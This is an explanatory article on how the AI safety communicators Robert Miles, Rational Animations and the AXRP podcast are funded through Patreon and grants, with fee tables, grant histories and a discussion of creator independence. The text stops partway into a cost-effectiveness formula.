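# Patreon funding of AI safety communicators: Robert Miles, Rational Animations and AXRP

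## Who are these three creators, and who can pay for free explanations of AI risk?

Robert Miles, Rational Animations and AXRP publish free explanations of the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Miles is a British science communicator with a YouTube channel. Rational Animations is a studio that makes animated YouTube videos. AXRP is a podcast on which Daniel Filan interviews AI safety researchers. All three collect monthly payments from followers through Patreon, a membership website, and have received grants from donors who want to make an AI catastrophe less likely.

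Someone who gives nothing sees the same video as someone who gives $50 a month, so the ordinary viewer has no need to pay. An extra viewer costs the creator almost nothing, but making the video can take weeks of reading, scripting and drawing. The money therefore has to come from people with some other reason to pay. Patrons (people who pay a creator a recurring sum through Patreon, often in return for small rewards) like the work and want more of it. Grantmakers think the explanations do good. Advertisers want the viewers' attention, and clients want something made for themselves.

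### The three creators

Miles first reached a large audience as a guest on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, and then started his own channel. By 2021, when the podcast host Spencer Greenberg interviewed him for Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)*, he was also reading out a weekly digest of alignment research as a podcast. His videos are technical explainers, typically on subjects such as the orthogonality thesis (a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal) and instrumental convergence (very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources). He told Greenberg that he wants each video to be the best one on its subject and often abandons a video part-way through, so his release schedule is sporadic. The channel had 145,000 subscribers on 8 March 2024, according to Soroush Pour's *Education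 & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)* (2024). That count is nearly three years old and leaves out people who know Miles only from Computerphile.

Emanuele Ascani and Michela Biancini, a couple, started Rational Animations in February 2021. That spring Ascani, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as Writer, introduced it as a channel about rationality and effective altruism, the movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. He did everything except the animation and graphics, including writing and narrating the scripts. The first animated videos covered Bitcoin, the halo effect and the planning fallacy, and AI became prominent later. By April 2025 the channel had 351,000 subscribers, and its description, reproduced in vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), called it a remote team of about 40 people with a particular focus on AI safety.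 *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*, from the commercial tracker OutlierKit, listed 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views on 17 August 2026.

The tracker's total overstates views of the animated work, because about 16% of it comes from a clip of Conway's Game of Life that predates the studio. Ascani built the channel on an older account of his, and the clip is still its most watched video, with 5.5 million views.

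AXRP, pronounced "axe-urp", is short for the AI X-risk Research Podcast, where "x-risk" means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Filan launched it in December 2020. He interviews researchers at length about their papers and asks how the work might reduce that risk. Every episode has a transcript on the podcast's website. Three people in succession have edited the podcast, and another has helped with transcription since August 2022. The episode numbers had reached 49 by June 2026, but Filan's episode list holds 58 because he gave some interviews decimal numbers.

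The three have different costs. AXRP, a podcast, needs an editor, a transcriber and a host with time to prepare. Miles's explainers take one person a long time to make. Rational Animations has to pay a staff of animators, so it needs to raise the most money each month.

### How Patreon works

A creator opens a page on Patreon and sets one or more tiers, each with a fixed monthly price and its own rewards. The rewards are usually cheap to provide. Miles offered access to a Discord chat server, which in May 2021 was open only to patrons and had about a hundred people on it. Filan has also set tiers for AXRP. People who don't subscribe can still watch the free videos and listen to the free episodes.

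A new patron chooses a tier and pays at once. According to Patreon's *How membership billing works*, the patron then pays again on the same day of each month. A patron who moves to a higher tier pays the outstanding amount immediately, while a move to a lower tier takes effect on the next billing date. If a card fails, Patreon retries it for about 30 days and then makes the patron a free member.

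Patrons can cancel at any time. Patreon's *What happens when I cancel?* explains that they keep their rewards until the next billing date and pay nothing after it. Some creators also offer annual memberships paid in advance, but patrons without one commit only to the current month.

Until recently creators could choose other billing models, including one that charged patrons for each post the creator marked as paid and nothing in a month without one. Patreon gave every creator until 1 November 2026 to move to the monthly model above, because Apple allows only that model for purchases inside the iPhone app. Monthly billing matters a good deal to a creator who publishes as irregularly as Miles, because it brings in money while he is still making a video.

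Axios' *Patreon expands access to discovery network to grow creators' paid audiences* reported in April 2026 that Patreon had 300,000 creators and nearly 80 million fans. The fan figure includes people who follow a creator there without paying. A member count on a creator's page can also include these free followers, and is then a poor guide to income.

### What reaches the creator from ten dollars

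Patreon's *Creator fees overview* lists two main deductions from patrons' payments. The platform fee is 10% of the payment for creators who published their pages after 4 August 2025, and less for most creators who published earlier and have kept their pages up without a break. The processing fee pays for handling the card, and for payouts in US dollars it is normally 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a $10 pledge under the standard plan, Patreon takes $1.00 and card processing takes 59 cents, which leaves the creator $8.41.

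| How the patron pays $10 | Platform fee | Card or Apple charge | Left for the creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| By card on the web, standard plan (10%) | $1.00 | $0.59 | $8.41 |
| By card on the web, older Pro plan (8%) | $0.80 | $0.59 | $8.61 |
| By card on the web, Founders plan (5%, closed since May 2019) | $0.50 | $0.46 | $9.04 |
| In the iPhone app, standard plan, creator absorbs Apple's fee | $1.00 | $3.00 | $6.00 |

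These sums leave out sales tax, which Patreon adds to the patron's bill in some places, and two smaller charges. Patreon takes 2.5%, or 25 cents of the $10, when a patron pays in a different currency from the one the creator receives. A US creator also pays 25 cents for each transfer of their balance to a bank.

Creators lose a larger share of small pledges because of the fixed 30-cent fee. On the standard plan, they keep only 57 cents of a $1 pledge. The older plans charge lower fees on payments of $3 or less, and creators on the Pro plan keep 77 cents of the same pledge.

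The three creators' Patreon plans are not public. All three were on Patreon well before August 2025, so the older rates should apply unless a page has gone offline at some point. Rational Animations and AXRP both began after the Founders plan closed, so their rate is most likely 8%.

Apple's charge can be larger than all the others together. Apple takes 30% of the price of memberships bought inside the iPhone app, according to Patreon's *Apple's requirement to use iOS in-app purchases*. The creator can absorb the charge, as in the last row of the table, or accept Patreon's default, which is to raise the price in the app. The $10 tier would then have to cost about $14.30 to leave $10 after Apple's share. According to MacRumors (2026), the rate falls to 15% once a subscription has run for more than a year, and a creator who absorbs the charge would then keep $7.50 of the $10. In the European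 Union, Apple (2026) cut the standard rate to 26% from 1 October, and the rate after the first year is also 15%.

Patrons can avoid all this by signing up on the web. In the United States, they can also do so from the iPhone app, which sends them to Patreon's own checkout. The app can do this because a court ruling in a case brought by the games company Epic stops Apple from blocking other ways to pay. Apple has taken the case to the Supreme Court. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) says the hearing is on 11 January and warns that a fee on such purchases could return during 2027.

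### How grantmakers decide

A patron decides alone, in a minute or two, whether to give, and the creator doesn't have to apply. Grantmakers ask for a plan and a budget, which a few people then judge, but a creator who gets a grant receives a large sum at once and knows how long it has to last.

Among these funders, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes the grants that most resemble a salary. It is a donor-supported fund, part of a group called EA Funds, and mostly makes small grants to individuals and small projects. Creators can apply at any time of year by filling in a form that describes the project and the sum needed. A small group of fund managers decides, many of them part-time and some of them working in AI safety themselves. Unlike patrons, the fund's donors don't choose which creators receive their money. Rational Animations got its first grant in April 2021 from another fund within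 EA Funds, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. The grant covered equipment, a narrator and six months of the animator's salary.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn mainly finances, makes grants in rounds with several evaluators. Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 round that Lightcone Infrastructure ran and Tallinn also mainly financed, had a budget of $5 million and about five evaluators. It invited requests from $5,000 to $5 million, on a form meant to take one or two hours, and promised an answer within 60 days, or 14 for urgent cases. Its organiser, Oliver Habryka, complained that existing funders could take months to reply. He was promoting an alternative, but he had made grants for both the LTFF and SFF himself.

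Both programmes combine their evaluators' judgements by a procedure known as the S-process. It runs in four steps:

1. Each evaluator states how valuable another dollar would be to each project at different levels of funding. Funders give each evaluator a notional budget.
2. A program spends each budget as if that evaluator were the only one.
3. Where several evaluators have paid for the same dollar of a project's funding, they share the cost and get the rest back. If four of them each give a podcast $1,000, the podcast receives $1,000 and each evaluator gets $750 back.
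4. Each evaluator's refund goes to whatever that person would fund next, and the program repeats the process until the refunds are close to zero.

The procedure is meant to stop funders from paying twice for one project, or from each holding back in the hope that another will pay. Because each evaluator has a separate budget, it also lets one enthusiastic evaluator get an unusual project, such as a YouTube channel, funded even if the others are indifferent. The funders see the evaluations before they commit, however, and may still change the amounts or withdraw.

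Professional staff at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, assess proposals and recommend grants, which are funded largely by Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants have tended to range from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions, which suits a studio with a payroll better than a lone podcaster. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024) lists one such grant, €1.37 million over two years for animation costs.

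Grants to the other two creators were much smaller and shorter. Habryka's examples of good past LTFF and SFF grants include $82,000 for a year of Miles's salary and $23,544 for Filan to make twelve more episodes. Even so, to match that salary on Patreon's 8% plan, Miles would have needed about 790 people to pledge $10 a month for a full year.

### Advertising, sponsorship and other income

Advertising here means the ads that YouTube sells and places around a video. The creator gets a share of the money, so income rises with views. Miles told Greenberg in 2021 that YouTube was not a source of income for him and that he treated it as free video hosting.

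In a sponsorship, a company deals directly with the creator and pays for a mention in the video or episode. The price depends on the creator's audience, and the creator can turn a sponsor down.

A paid commission is contract work in which a client pays the creator to make something. Rational Animations has advertised that it takes commissions, from storyboards and scripts to complete films. Commissions can keep a team of animators employed between grants, but they take time away from the channel's own videos.

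The remainder comes from donations outside Patreon. Filan accepts them through Ko-fi, a site for tips and small gifts, and also ran a store for a time. Rational Animations became a tax-exempt US charity in October 2024, as Ascani explained in an advertisement for independent board members. American donors can therefore deduct their gifts.

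## How much came from patrons, and how much from grants?

Rational Animations had received about $4.4 million by September 2025, apparently nearly all of it in grants. Miles received about $300,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund between 2019 and 2023, and probably another $97,000 from Lightspeed Grants. AXRP got about $76,000 from the same two sources. No figures for monthly Patreon income or the number of paying patrons turned up for any of the three, so the split between patrons and grants is unknown.

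The grant records have gaps too. The LTFF made public reports optional in 2021. In the fund's report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues wrote that 13 grantees (totaling $529,819) had asked for no public report and another 25 (totaling $790,251) had asked for anonymity. Those two groups received about a quarter of what the fund paid out. The tables below have nothing from 2025 or 2026, but they could easily be missing an LTFF grant made after March 2024, when that report ends.

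### Patreon income

Patreon lets creators hide their earnings and their number of paying members. The closest figure to a patron count for Miles is from May 2021, when about a hundred people were on his patrons-only Discord server. He may have had more patrons, since some never join a creator's server.

Even an exact count of patrons is little help in estimating income without knowing how much each one pays. On Patreon's older 8% plan, a creator with 100 patrons receives $77 a month after fees if each pays $1, and $4,425 if each pays $50.

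One rough estimate of Rational Animations' funding would include patrons. Marcus Abramovitch (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, added up the large grants he could find and added about 10% for individuals and smaller grantmakers, which would be roughly $320,000 over the channel's life. The 10% was an assumption and doesn't separate patrons from other donors. AXRP has no comparable estimate.

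### Robert Miles

| Date | Source | Amount | Purpose | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | His own money | Not found | Early videos | His own account |
| Early 2019 | LTFF | $39,000 | Videos on AI alignment | Published |
| September 2020 | LTFF | $60,000 | Videos, and media help for AI safety organisations | Published |
| 2022 | LTFF | $82,000 | A year's salary | Published |
| Second half of 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $97,000 | Probably the AI Safety Info website | Published as a recommendation |
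| 2023 | LTFF | $121,575 | A year's stipend, contractors and expenses | Published |
| All years | Patreon | Not found | | |

The four Long-Term Future Fund grants total $302,575, or $60,500 a year over about five years. Roughly 590 patrons paying $10 a month on the 8% plan would have brought in the same yearly amount. The list has no grant for 2021, so the $60,000 grant from September 2020 may have had to last well over a year.

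In a September 2025 comment under Abramovitch's post, Miles wrote that his early work was self-funded, and that he thought he had first asked for money in 2018 and got about $40,000 for a year. The date fits his application to the LTFF in the round before its first grant to him, and the amount fits the $39,000. Zhang and colleagues also describe the fund as his first significant funder. Miles didn't mention Patreon, so it isn't clear whether "self-funded" includes money from patrons.

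He put his total funding at about $300,000. He hadn't kept track of his grants, so he got the number by asking Deep Research, an AI search tool, and had expected it to be higher. Abramovitch had also found about $300,000 on the Donations List Website, which collects published grants. Both numbers most likely come from the same LTFF reports, so his figure probably doesn't independently confirm the fund's records.

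Neither seems to include the $97,000 from Lightspeed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published Lightspeed's awards alongside its own, and one line reads "Miles AI Safety Info". AI Safety Info is a large online FAQ that Miles was helping to build, so he is almost certainly the recipient. The table says the purpose will be announced later, and it lists the amount the funder intended to give, which may differ from what Miles received. If he received the full $97,000, his grants total $399,575, about a third more than he thought.

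Abramovitch used a much larger number, $1 million, for the cost of Miles's channel, assuming $100,000 a year for ten years. Austin, who worked on the estimates with him, explained in the comments that this was meant to include opportunity cost, or what Miles could have earned elsewhere during his unpaid or underpaid time. So the $1 million is an estimate of what the videos cost to make, and most of it is money nobody paid him. Austin added that he would have expected Miles to have a larger source of income than the LTFF.

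The $121,575 LTFF grant covered Miles's podcast appearances, help for researchers, an online community and the FAQ, as well as the channel. It included $71,000 for Miles and $50,000 for contractors and other expenses. Ashgro Inc, his fiscal sponsor (an organisation that handles grant money on a project's behalf), administered the grant.

The $71,000 stipend was the amount Miles had asked for. It was $11,000 less than his 2022 grant, and Zhang and colleagues thought it was well below what he could earn elsewhere. Habryka has said his own rule of thumb for LTFF stipends is to start 30% below an industry salary, then add 20% to 40% for self-employed grantees, who have to pay for things like health insurance. Under that rule, a self-employed grantee gets 84% to 98% of industry pay.

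Some people around Miles had their own grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table lists a separate $99,000 for "Stampy's AI Safety Info", apparently the team behind the same FAQ. The LTFF gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that works on AI Safety Info among about 15 projects. One of its leaders had helped moderate Miles's Discord. These grants paid for work that Miles would otherwise have had to fund or do himself, but they were not income for him.

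### Rational Animations

| Date | Source | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund | Not found | |
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy, two grants | $285,000 | Published |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $400,000 | Reported by Abramovitch |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | Published |
| February 2024 | Open Philanthropy | €1,370,000 ($1,495,355), first listed as €2,740,000 ($2,980,355) | Published, then revised |
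| All years | Patreon | Not found | |
| **To September 2025** | **All grants** | **$4,395,132** | **Confirmed by the channel to Abramovitch** |

Open Philanthropy is by far the largest funder in the table. It invited applications for outreach projects in 2021 and made two grants to the channel from that call. In 2023 it recommended $1 million for animation costs, which the earlier grants had also covered.

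Open Philanthropy first listed the 2024 grant as €2.74 million over two years, and still listed that amount in May 2024. Good Ventures lists it as €1.37 million, also over two years, and notes that the amount changed in January 2025. Neither funder explains the change. The original grant would have paid for about €114,000 of animation a month, and the revised one pays for about €57,000.

The euro figure fell by exactly half, but the dollar figure fell by slightly less than half. The dollar reduction was a round number, $1,485,000, while the remaining $1,495,355 is exact to the dollar. This would make sense if the grant had two yearly instalments, the first converted at a known exchange rate and the second only estimated, and Open Philanthropy removed the second from the listing.

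The channel may not have lost the money. Rational Animations had become a US charity three months before the change, and Open Philanthropy may have replaced the second instalment with a new grant to the charity. This is a guess from the timing. Open Philanthropy revised the listing again in October 2025, but the sums here are based on the January 2025 amount.

Abramovitch first estimated about $3.5 million for the channel by adding his extra 10% to the Open Philanthropy grants and the FTX money. Rational Animations then told him it had spent more and received more grants than that, and gave him the total of $4,395,132. The published Open Philanthropy grants and the FTX money come to $3,180,355, which leaves $1,214,777 unaccounted for. The Infrastructure Fund's grant accounts for some of that, but it covered only a few early costs and was probably nowhere near a million dollars.

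At least two things could explain the missing $1.2 million. Other funders may have given most of it, or Open Philanthropy may have paid the second half of the 2024 grant. In the second case, Open Philanthropy's grants come to $4,265,355, which leaves only $129,777 from everyone else. That is possible only if the channel's total leaves out most of the $400,000 from FTX, because including all of it would put the grants about $270,000 above that total.

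The FTX Future Fund's $400,000 grant to Rational Animations could be left out of the grant total. The fund was the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, and the exchange's administrators later tried to recover some of the fund's gifts. It is not clear from Abramovitch's post whether Rational Animations kept the money.

Under either version, grants paid for most of the channel, because patrons could hardly have supplied this much money. The $4.4 million works out at about $80,000 a month from February 2021 to September 2025. To raise that on the 8% plan, Rational Animations would have needed about 9,300 patrons paying $10 a month throughout. That is about one in 38 of its subscribers in April 2025, and it had fewer subscribers for most of the period.

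### AXRP

| Date | Source | Amount | Purpose | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | LTFF | $5,280 | Technical support | Published |
| Between January 2022 and April 2023 | LTFF | $23,544 | 12 episodes | Published |
| Second half of 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $2,200 | Not stated | Published as a recommendation |
| Date not found | LTFF | $44,802 | 18 episodes | Published |
| All years | Patreon and Ko-fi | Not found | | |

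These four grants total $75,826. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists the first. The second paid for Filan's time, hosting, editing and transcription, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The two larger grants were together for 30 episodes, about half of the 58 on Filan's list by June 2026.

Lightspeed gave the podcast $2,200, in a first tranche of $1,200 and a second of $1,000. That was less than a tenth of the $23,544 that Habryka had named as a model grant in *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th*. The amount Filan requested is not public.

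The LTFF paid $1,962 an episode under the 12-episode grant and $2,489 under the 18-episode one, an increase of 27%. AXRP has published a little under one episode a month since December 2020, so the cost of one episode is roughly what it needs each month. At the higher rate, 125 patrons paying $20 a month would cover that cost before fees. After card charges and Patreon's cut on the 8% plan, it would take 143.

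| Monthly pledge | Left after fees (8% plan) | Patrons needed before fees | Patrons needed after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $4.15 | 498 | 600 |
| $10 | $8.61 | 249 | 290 |
| $20 | $17.52 | 125 | 143 |

If every $20 patron had joined through the iPhone app and Filan had absorbed Apple's 30% charge, he would need about 200 of them. A specialist podcast might still reach that number, whereas Rational Animations would need thousands of patrons to cover its costs.

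### Where the LTFF's money came from

None of the three received a direct grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the second half of 2023. The fund's table for that round lists amounts for Miles and Filan only in the Lightspeed column, and doesn't list Rational Animations. Any of them could have received a direct grant at another time, since the table covers only one round.

SFF did give money to the LTFF, which then chose its own grantees. In the same round, the LTFF was due $564,000 through SFF and $197,659 through Lightspeed, all from Jaan Tallinn. Together these equal about 14% of what the LTFF paid out between May 2023 and March 2024. Two years earlier, the fund had received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *July 2021*). Adding these sums to the LTFF's grants to Miles and Filan would count some of the same dollars twice.

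Open Philanthropy also supported the LTFF and supplied about 45% of its funding in 2022. If that share applied evenly to every grant, about $37,000 of the $82,000 Miles received that year came from Open Philanthropy. The two funders began to separate in 2023. As a transitional measure, Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for every dollar small donors gave to the LTFF, up to $3.5 million, and the donors gave enough to claim the full amount.

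## Did patron money make the creators more independent or change what they made?

Miles has said his patrons are part of the reason he can ignore view counts, and Filan wanted patrons partly to rely less on grants. Neither has published what share of his costs patrons cover. For Rational Animations, patron money could only have been a supplement to other funding. There is no sign that patrons changed the subjects any of the three chose.

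Independence can mean being able to continue after losing any one funder, deciding what to say without a funder's approval, or not having to care how many people watch. A creator can have one of these without the others. For example, someone living on a single grant can ignore view counts but could still be out of work when the grant ends.

### Freedom from any single funder

Filan opened his Patreon page in February 2023, a little over two years after AXRP's first episode. In the same announcement, AXRP's *Store, Patreon, Video*, he introduced a Ko-fi page and a store selling T-shirts, hoodies and stickers. In June 2023, about five months later, he told listeners on AXRP's website that the store would close in a week, without saying why, and described the rewards for patrons. He made those rewards more generous in September 2024, as announced in AXRP's *New Patreon tiers + MATS applications*.

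| Monthly price | Reward in June 2023 | Reward from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | None listed | Pictures of the notes Filan makes before and during interviews |
| $20 | His episode notes | The notes, and the patron's name on screen at the end of YouTube videos |
| $50 | A "currently very high" chance of being thanked by name | The notes, the name on screen under "Super-patrons", and spoken thanks |

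These rewards take Filan little extra time, because he makes the notes anyway. They also suggest that few people paid $50, since he can read out every name only if the list is short.

Filan promised in June 2023 that interviews would always be free. He said that support gave him a better sense of how many people got value from the podcast and how much time he should spend on it. On AXRP's page for supporters, he adds that it also shows funders how many people value the podcast, and that it diversifies his funding beyond the LTFF and Lightspeed Grants. So he wanted patrons partly as evidence for grantmakers. He receives only about $4 a month from a $5 patron, but having a hundred of them would help a grant application. The evidence is rough, because most people who value a free podcast never pay for it.

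Some grantmakers also wanted the people they funded to have other sources of money. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 report, Adam Gleave explained why the fund had covered only about a fifth of the budget of AI Impacts, a research nonprofit. Paying a "fair share", he wrote, encourages organisations to find several funders, which makes them less exposed if one drops out.

By September 2024 Filan also had a job at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. A salary probably protects him from the loss of a grant better than a few dozen patrons could, although the job takes time he could spend on interviews. The job also created a possible conflict of interest, because he advertised MATS in the same post as the new tiers and named five of its mentors who had been his guests. He disclosed that he worked there and said MATS wasn't paying him for the advertisement.

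Rational Animations had a Patreon page almost from the start. In May 2021, a reader of Writer's *Introducing Rational Animations* pointed out that the link Ascani had posted a month earlier was dead. By then the channel already had its first grant.

Even 500 patrons pledging $10 a month would have brought in about $4,300 a month after fees, or roughly 5% of what the channel received in grants. In the comments under *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, Abramovitch wrote that the channel had spent more than all the other creators he compared combined. For a solo creator, the same 500 patrons could cover a good part of a modest salary.

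In March 2024, a month after its largest Open Philanthropy grant, Rational Animations also tried to widen its income by offering animation and writing services to outside clients. Asked whether it would specialise in something like altruistic causes, it replied that it wasn't committing to any niche. Commissions make a studio less reliant on one grantmaker, but the client decides what each film is about. The studio hasn't published its income from this work.

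### Freedom over content

The LTFF put few formal conditions on Miles. In his 2019 explanation of the fund's first grant to Miles, Habryka wrote that his hopes for how grantees would spend the money were not restrictions. Apart from legal limits, grantees only had to spend it on some version of the project they had applied for.

Miles had designed that project himself. He wanted to convince technically minded young people that AI safety was a real research field with hard open problems and jobs. He also wanted to give people in the field explanations they could share, and to push himself to study enough to become a researcher.

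Habryka disagreed with Miles about working with RAISE, a small group building an online course on AI safety. Miles had joined RAISE as a lecturer and, in the previous grant round, had asked the LTFF for money to make videos for the course. Habryka had doubts about the product RAISE was developing and thought Miles would do better to make his own videos and help other organisations. He still recommended the $39,000, and said he wanted Miles to feel free to continue with RAISE if Miles thought it was the most valuable project.

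That freedom soon mattered little, because the LTFF also turned down RAISE's own request for money and a major AI safety research organisation declined to keep funding it. RAISE's founder recalled in *RAISE post mortem* that the group at first never had more than two months' money in hand, and that he spent nearly all his time on overhead. He was out of money, tired and less convinced that the course mattered, and RAISE stopped operating in June 2019. Miles still had his grant and kept making videos.

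Miles's collaboration with RAISE ended partly because of the fund's decision about RAISE, though the fund never told him to leave. Patrons could have paid for Miles's own hours on the course, but they could not easily have kept the whole course running, since it had the equivalent of about four full-time workers at its peak.

Habryka also liked what Miles was already saying. He praised Miles for presenting alignment as a technical problem, keeping it out of party politics and asking researchers which ideas needed better explanations. When Habryka recommended a second grant in 2020, he thought there was at least a 5% chance that growing the field at that time would be harmful, but he trusted Miles to act appropriately if so. Habryka was therefore giving freedom to someone he already agreed with on most things. This is little evidence of how the LTFF would treat a communicator whose message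 its managers disliked.

Rational Animations had somewhat narrower terms. Open Philanthropy gave its first two grants for the animation costs of videos about AI and AI risk, along with rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology. It used the same wording for its May 2023 grant and in *Rational Animations video animation costs*, on the 2024 grant, and Good Ventures repeats it. That description let Ascani choose among many subjects but limited the money to animation costs. None of these descriptions mentions script approval, but the full grant agreements are not public and may contain other terms.

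Patrons had little formal say over the work of any of the three. None of Filan's tiers gives patrons a vote on guests or questions. In the episodes, the only change he linked to Patreon is that he thanks people at the end.

Miles's patrons were more active, but in the comments rather than the videos. He told Clearer Thinking in 2021 that a bot called Stampy copied viewers' questions from YouTube into his patrons' Discord server. Members drafted answers and voted for them with stamps. Members' stamps carried more weight if others had stamped their own answers, and Miles gave himself a fixed score so that the system started from his judgement. Once an answer had enough stamps, Stampy could post it on YouTube.

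People who paid nothing could also influence the work. Ascani renamed his first two animated videos after a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum said the titles had little obvious connection to rationality. Filan asks every listener for feedback by email and says the audience is small enough that one person's opinion can help him improve the show.

### Freedom from chasing views

Miles gave his fullest account of what patronage meant to him in the same 2021 interview. He blamed advertising for much of what was wrong with science programmes on television, because a channel that sells viewers' attention has little reason to care about anything except the number of viewers. He thanked both his patrons and the LTFF for freeing him to aim for good work instead. He was also glad not to depend on YouTube, which rewards creators who upload often.

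This is good evidence that money from outside YouTube helped Miles, but it doesn't show how much of that help came from patrons and how much from the LTFF. The LTFF had given him $60,000 only eight months earlier, which might have been enough to free him from advertising without any patrons. Miles hasn't published a breakdown of how he spent patrons' money.

His examples don't favour patrons over institutions either. He named the BBC and the American public broadcaster PBS as places that could make better science programmes, and both have large institutional budgets. He also described Patreon as partly a return to how artists used to live, except that they usually had a few rich patrons instead of many small ones. By that description, the LTFF resembles the older kind of patron. His argument is mainly against advertising, and a grant can replace advertising money as well as Patreon can.

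Habryka partly agreed with Miles about views. In 2019 he praised Miles for wanting to interest future researchers and for not chasing views at the expense of good explanations. In 2020 he repeated the praise, but also noted that average views on Miles's videos appeared to have grown fivefold. A grantmaker who doesn't want a creator to maximise views may still consider them when deciding whether to renew a grant, while a patron who likes slow, careful videos can keep paying without checking them.

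Filan's approach differs a little from Miles's. He said financial support helps him decide how much time to give AXRP, so losing patrons could lead him to make fewer episodes. Patron funding still gives him less reason to simplify the show than advertising would, because a hundred committed listeners can matter more to him than ten thousand casual ones.

### What they published, and when

Filan's episode list has no dates, but his three Patreon announcements appear in order among the episodes, so the list shows how many episodes he released between announcements but not how many he released each year.

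| Period | Funding change at the start | Episodes | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to February 2023 | Podcast begins | 20 | 0.8 |
| February to June 2023 | Patreon, Ko-fi and store open | 3 | 0.7 |
| June 2023 to September 2024 | Store closes | 13 | 0.9 |
| September 2024 to June 2026 | More generous tiers | 22 | 1.0 |

The averages are estimates from the months of the announcements. AXRP's output rose slightly after Filan improved the rewards, but nine of the last 22 episodes are the interviews he numbered 38.0 to 38.8. Without them, the rate is about 0.6 episodes a month, lower than before he had a Patreon page.

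Grants are just as hard to match to episodes, because the largest has no known date and the second largest can be dated only to within about 16 months.

Ascani, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Writer, announced 18 Rational Animations videos there between late September 2023 and July 2025. Five came out by the end of 2023, seven in 2024 and six in the first seven months of 2025. He may not have posted about every upload, so these are minimum counts.

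Rational Animations' run of videos in late 2023 began about four months after Open Philanthropy's $1 million grant. The larger grant of February 2024 was followed by a slower period, but the studio was also starting to take outside work, and it became a charity later that year. Some films may also have taken longer to animate. The dates of changes to its Patreon page could not be found, so they can't be compared with the timing of the videos.

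The subjects changed more clearly. About half of the videos announced up to mid-July 2024 were about AI, and the others included films on extreme poverty and the fall in deaths from diarrhoea. Seven of the eight announced after that were about AI, including two told as stories and one made with the campaign group ControlAI. Open Philanthropy had described its grants in the same words since 2021, so a change in their stated purpose can't explain the shift. Possible reasons include growing public interest in AI and Ascani's own interests.

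We found no yearly count of Miles's videos. He went about a year without a new video around the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, then made one about what had happened in the meantime. His largest LTFF grant also dates from 2023, so more money did not quickly lead to more videos on his channel. That grant also covered other work. In 2021 he was already helping research organisations explain their ideas, and his perfectionism would slow him down however much money he had.

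This timing does not show that a grant or a new tier caused a creator to make more or less. There are too few funding changes to compare, and each creator had other work at the same time. Complete records from late 2026 would extend the comparison but would still not establish the cause.

### Can patrons protect a creator's independence?

One argument for patron funding is that no single patron has much power over the creator. If a hundred patrons pay the same amount and one cancels over a video, the creator loses 1% of that income. If a grantmaker declines to renew a salary, the creator may lose all of it. A funder can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the work, as the FTX Future Fund did in 2022.

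3Blue1Brown, a popular mathematics channel, similarly argues on its page for supporters that large institutions almost always attach conditions to their money, while people who choose what to pay want only a good video. Viewers' contributions have also made the channel more independent by allowing it to give up sponsored content. But it has an audience of millions and a subject less contentious than AI safety. Miles and Filan have smaller audiences to ask for support, and Rational Animations has much higher costs than either.

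Patreon also lets small donors choose which projects to support. The LTFF said in 2020 that it focused on researchers and small projects partly because individual donors could not easily make grants to them. Someone who wants to support AXRP can now do so through Patreon for $5 a month, without the fund's agreement.

The main objection is that there are too few patrons. A creator who gets 5% of their budget from patrons is still in serious trouble when the main grant ends. Abramovitch expected the best AI safety videos to pay for themselves eventually, but most of the channels he compared still relied on donations. AXRP has the best chance of covering its costs from patrons, because 143 of them paying $20 would be enough. It is not known how close Filan is to that number.

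Patrons may also be too similar to the grantmakers to make the creators more independent. People who pay to see a host's notes for an interview about alignment research probably share many views with the LTFF's managers, some of whom work in the field. Miles's patrons may be more varied, since many of his viewers found him through Computerphile. Both are guesses, because none of the three has published anything about who their patrons are.

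Like-minded patrons could still support a creator if a grantmaker ran out of money or took months to reply. They would be less help to a creator who came to believe that the usual case for AI risk was wrong, because patrons and grantmakers might both stop funding them. None of the three is known to have lost patrons or a grant over something they published.

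## How much attention did the money buy?

Viewers have watched about 153 minutes of Miles's own channel for every dollar the Long-Term Future Fund gave him. For Rational Animations, the figure is probably below 30 minutes per dollar of grants. Both figures leave out money from patrons. Miles's figure falls by more than two-thirds if his unpaid time counts as a cost. No comparable figure turned up for AXRP.

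Most of the evidence comes from *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, a September 2025 analysis by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen. Chen works at Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, and Abramovitch directs some of its grants. When Chen introduced the analysis to Manifund's readers, he explained that AI safety videos were among the site's most popular projects and that he wanted better estimates of what the videos achieved. The analysis didn't rank AXRP or list anyone's Patreon income.

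### How the ranking worked

The basic unit was the viewer minute, which is one minute of video watched by one person. Abramovitch then adjusted for quality:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

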